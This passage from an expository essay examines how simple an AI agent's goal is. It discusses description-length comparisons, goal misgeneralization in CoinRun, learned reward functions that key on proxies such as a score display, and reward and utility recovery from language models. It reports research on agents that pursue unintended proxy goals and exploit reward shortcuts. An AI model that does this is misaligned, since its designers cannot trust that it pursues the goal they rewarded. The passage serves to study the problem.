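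After n moves, each from a different cell with such a tie, the table takes 2n bits and the goal takes 6.6 + n bits. If one of only two possible rules ("sideways first" or "up or down first") settles every tie, the goal and the rule together take 7.6 bits for any number of moves.

| Moves seen from cells with a tie | Table of moves | Target and one bit per tie | Target and a rule for ties |
|---|---|---|---|
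| 3 | 6 | 9.6 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 8 | 10.6 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 12 | 12.6 | 7.6 |
| 7 | 14 | 13.6 | 7.6 |

The goal with a rule becomes the shortest description after four moves. Without a rule, the goal takes seven moves to become shorter than the table.

If the agent walks from one corner to the opposite one, going sideways first, the observer sees 18 moves. Describing those moves takes 36 bits with the table and 7.6 with the goal and its rule. If each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, the goal is about 340 million times as likely as the table. There are 200 combinations of a target and a rule, so the chance that a randomly filled table would match at least one of them on all 18 moves is at most one in 340 million.

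This comparison assumes that the observer already knows the grid, the possible targets and how the agent plans, and that the agent never makes a mistake. A single wrong move would rule out the goal unless the description could mark exceptions. Marking one exception in 20 moves would take about six bits, and the goal would still give a much shorter description.

The choice of rival explanations matters more. Eight rules have the form "go in one direction until you reach the wall, then turn left or right", so naming one takes 3 bits. If the agent's target is the top right corner, "go right until you reach the wall, then turn left" describes its walk without mentioning a target, and is shorter than the goal. The rule and the goal prescribe the same move in every cell, so watching the agent on this grid can't show which one it follows. Adding a wall in the middle of the grid could, because an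 agent that wants to reach the corner would go around it.

If the table wins, the observer learns less, only that the goals on the list fit badly. The agent's goal could still be simple, because the pseudorandom agent, whose goal has a short description, would produce the same result.

### One training record, several short goals

Several short goals can fit the same behavior, as an experiment with the video game CoinRun shows. In the game, a character starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. "Get the coin", "get to the wall" and "move right" all fitted the behavior it learned.

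Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

To find out whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time. So two changes to the game ruled out two of the three possible goals.

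Counting how often the agent gets the coin isn't enough, because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a program that chose at random among three ways of moving right.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent was much more likely to go for the coin if just 2 percent of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 percent of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In these more varied levels, "move right" no longer earned as much reward as "get the coin".

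All three candidate goals are only a few words long, so knowing that the agent's goal was simple wouldn't have helped predict what it would do. It would help only if training reliably picked the simplest goal that fits. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, suggests that it does. A goal that takes fewer parameters to specify leaves more of the network's parameters free to vary, so more networks pursue that goal and training is more likely to find one of them. The post reports no experiments, and a commenter suspected that the order in which a network learns things matters more.

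Two other experiments by Langosco and colleagues suggest that the length of a goal in words, at least, is a poor guide to which goal an agent learns. In one, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and was then offered a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, although "go to yellow things" is no shorter than "go to lines".

In the other, an agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the ratio was reversed, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, a longer description than "open chests". They suggest that a substitute goal can also be easier to learn because it offers more frequent feedback, as keys do here.

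Langosco and colleagues also compared description lengths on a grid, adapting Orseau and colleagues' method for distinguishing agents from devices. They listed one possible goal for each accessible square. When a policy kept going to where the goal had been during training, describing it as an agent took about 20 bits and describing it as a device took 43. For a policy that got stuck when its starting place changed, the agent description took 104 bits and the device description 100. By this comparison, the first policy was competently pursuing a short but wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a sensible list of goals is hard to choose.

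### What a learned reward function computes

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, expect goals to stay simpler than policies. They expect the complexity of human objectives to stay constant or grow slowly, while agents' methods could become much more complicated as the agents get more capable. They borrow Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will get there.

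As with Simon's ant, much of the apparent complexity comes from the surroundings. Someone with a map who knew that the driver always took the shortest route could predict every turn. More capable agents may also simply be short planning programs that search for longer, though it can take more effort to understand how they choose their actions. Michaud and colleagues present this as a reason to study reward functions, but they don't measure the complexity of goals or policies.

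Experiments by Michaud and colleagues show how hard it can be to recognize a simple reward function. On a small grid, an agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal block, which was in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The researchers trained a neural network to predict this reward from images of the grid before and after each move. They then calculated how much small changes to each pixel would affect the prediction, and found that changes to the image from before the move had almost no effect. The network therefore couldn't be computing the reward as the game did, by checking whether the agent now covered a block that was visible earlier.

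They guessed that the network had learned the rule "if a goal block is visible, output 0, otherwise output 1". This works in the game because the agent hides the block when it reaches it. To test the guess, they made up images that never occur in the game:

| Change to the images | Correct reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goal blocks, with the agent reaching one | 1 | About 0 |
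| Many goal blocks, with the agent reaching one | 1 | Negative |

The network had many weights but computed something close to a one-line rule, so the number of parameters in a learned reward function is a poor measure of the reward's complexity.

The learned rule could still guide an agent. In a version of the game with goal blocks in both corners, the network's predictions were badly off, yet agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The network predicted a slightly negative reward for not reaching a block and about 0 for reaching one, so reaching one was still better. Michaud and colleagues point out that the rule would fail completely if the grid contained an object that destroyed all the goal blocks, because the agent would head for that object.

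In the Atari game Seaquest, the network that predicted points was most sensitive to the score display, which changes when the player earns a point. A rule that checks whether the score changed is much shorter than one that describes what earns points in the game. With the score hidden, the network's predictions became noisy, but an agent trained on them still collected 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward.

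### Games that people invent

Most of these goals are simple because researchers chose simple tasks. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) studied the goals people set themselves by asking participants to invent single-player games in a virtual child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture. They collected 98 games and translated each by hand into a program that computes a score from a record of the player's actions. A typical program might count how often a ball leaves the player's hand, flies through the air and lands in the bin.

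The translation lets us count the parts that goals share. If we ignore which objects a game uses, the programs contain 126 different structures, such as "the player holds an object". The five most common ones make up 47.5 percent of all occurrences, while 63 appear only once. These figures imply that a code fitted to the collection could represent a common structure in three or four bits, but would use about nine for one that appears only once. Someone who already knows many games can therefore describe a typical new game in fewer bits than one with original ideas.

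Davidson and colleagues also built a model that generates new games by recombining and changing parts of these programs. When a generated game resembled participants' games in its general features, people rated it about as human-like, understandable and fun as those games. Generated games of kinds that no participant had invented scored about 1.4 points lower for human likeness on a five-point scale. So the programs capture much of what makes these games seem human, but combining sensible parts doesn't always produce a sensible goal.

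This is evidence that short programs can express a range of human goals, but the collection favors goals that such programs can express. Participants had to include a scoring system, and Davidson and colleagues left out six games as unclear or underspecified and two more as too complex to model. They also say it isn't obvious how to write a goal such as "I want to do well in school" as a program.

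The participants described their games in words, so the experiment doesn't test whether an observer could recover a goal from behavior. Davidson and colleagues suggest that future methods for inferring goals from actions could use goal programs as the candidates. Such a method would have many more candidates than the 100 targets on the grid, and it could measure the length of each program.

### Rewards and utilities fitted to language models

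Since 2024, several groups have tried to recover goals from the behavior of language models. Developers often train these models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers, so researchers can choose the reward and check whether they recover it.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to avoid toxic language. They then looked for a reward that scored harmless text above toxic text. This reward was a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's hidden state, its internal representation of the text. The recovered rewards classified 84 percent of sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger one.

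The list of weights is short compared with the model, but it can't be interpreted without the hidden states, so a complete description of the reward must include the network that produces them. The list also isn't unique. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. They show eight that performed about equally well but gave quite different scores. Some mainly punished toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text.

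Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) track this uncertainty in *The Alignment Auditor*. They calculate a probability distribution over all possible lists of weights, rather than a single list, and update it as they see more pairs of answers, one from the trained model and one from the original. They treat a narrower distribution as evidence that fewer rewards remain possible.

However, the distribution would narrow even if no weighted sum described the true reward. In their model, each comparison adds information about the weights, so if the fit is computed exactly, the range for each weight can only shrink. The narrowing shows which weighted sum fits best, but not whether the reward needs a more complex form. A better check is to train the original model on the inferred reward. Bou and colleagues report that this reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward.

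In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a neural network as the reward and train it to pick out the trained model's answer when it is mixed with four answers from the original model. They tested this with five known reward models. The correlation between the recovered and true rankings of answers ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. When they trained the original model on the recovered rewards, a judge preferred its answers to the target model's 46 to 49 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean the two were equally good.

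The mathematics behind the method implies that a fitting reward always exists. If the trained model gives an answer y with probability π_E(y) and the original gives it with probability π₀(y), then

R(y) = log(π_E(y)/π₀(y)) + a number that depends only on the question

fits perfectly, apart from the scale. Anyone who has both models can compute such a reward with a few extra instructions, whatever the training did. A successful fit therefore doesn't show that the model has a goal simpler than the change in its behavior.

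Beigi and colleagues found that larger reward networks recovered the reward better, up to about 100 million parameters. They suggest that beyond this point, the limit is how much information the pairs of answers contain, so the figure shouldn't be read as the size of the goal. Much of their reward's structure could also be summarized briefly. For a model that had learned to write overlong answers, they traced the problem to 22 features of the reward network, which fell into four groups: elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. They needed examples of the bad behavior to find these features, so the method can miss problems that nobody has noticed yet.

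In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which included "You receive a pet parrot". They fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average and a variance. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

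Such consistency makes the choices much shorter to describe. A table of unrelated choices would take one bit for each of the list's 124,750 pairs, while a ranking of the 500 outcomes takes only about 3,800 bits. But a ranking still places each outcome separately, without a principle that explains the order. Mazeika and colleagues also found that when outcomes differ only in quantity, such as the number of lives saved in a country, the utility is often close to a·ln(N) + b, so two numbers, a and b, cover every quantity N.

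A utility function that summarizes one kind of choice may have little to do with the rest of a model's behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models in the same way, and the utilities predicted 94 percent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to translate texts and to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports. In each prompt, they told the model that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if its work won a competition. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other.

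| What differed between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| An outcome high in the model's ranking or a low one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make an effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" in the description of the writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome or none | 40.5% |

The result in the first row is indistinguishable from chance. The other rows show that prompts could make the models write better or worse, and that the judges noticed the difference. The models may have treated the sponsor's promise as fictional, although the harmful outcomes did affect their work. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices are not evidence that a preference motivates a model elsewhere. So the 3,800 bits of a ranking describe how a model answers a certain kind of question, not the size of a goal behind everything it does.

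### What interventions and internals add

Interventions help most when an observer has a few candidate goals and can create a situation in which those goals would lead to different actions. Moving the coin in CoinRun created such a situation, as did the permeable wall and the made-up images of the grid. Watching more levels with the coin at the right end would never have shown whether the agent's goal was "get the coin" or "move right".

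Putting the pseudorandom agent in new cells doesn't help the observer. Each new cell reveals two more bits of the agent's table, and these look as random as the rest. Someone who could read the agent's program would immediately find the generator and the 256-bit seed. They could then check that the program reproduces the table, which would prove that a short goal is enough to produce it.

The length of the program that runs an agent is an upper limit on the complexity of its policy, and therefore on the complexity of the simplest goal that fits its behavior. For a network with a million 32-bit parameters, the limit is 32 million bits plus the length of the code that runs it. The actual complexity can be far lower, as with the network that only checked whether a goal block was visible.

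Examining an agent's internals can also reveal more than one candidate for its goal. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward during training. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. When the end wall was permeable, the estimates were highest just before the agent reached the wall, but the actor kept going. An observer who inferred the goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop there.

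Something similar may be true of language models. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's utilities from its hidden states with a simple weighted sum, and for the largest models the predictions were nearly as accurate as the fitted table. This shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it when it writes an essay. To find out, researchers would have to change the part of the hidden state that carries this information and see whether the essay changes.

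Chaitin's limit also applies to observers who can read an agent's program. The complete list of a network's weights is a longer string, and nobody can prove that a particular long string has no short description. Records of how the network was made can make a short description very unlikely, for example if its starting weights came from physical noise. Even then, the network's policy could be simple, because two networks with entirely different weights can compute the same simple policy.
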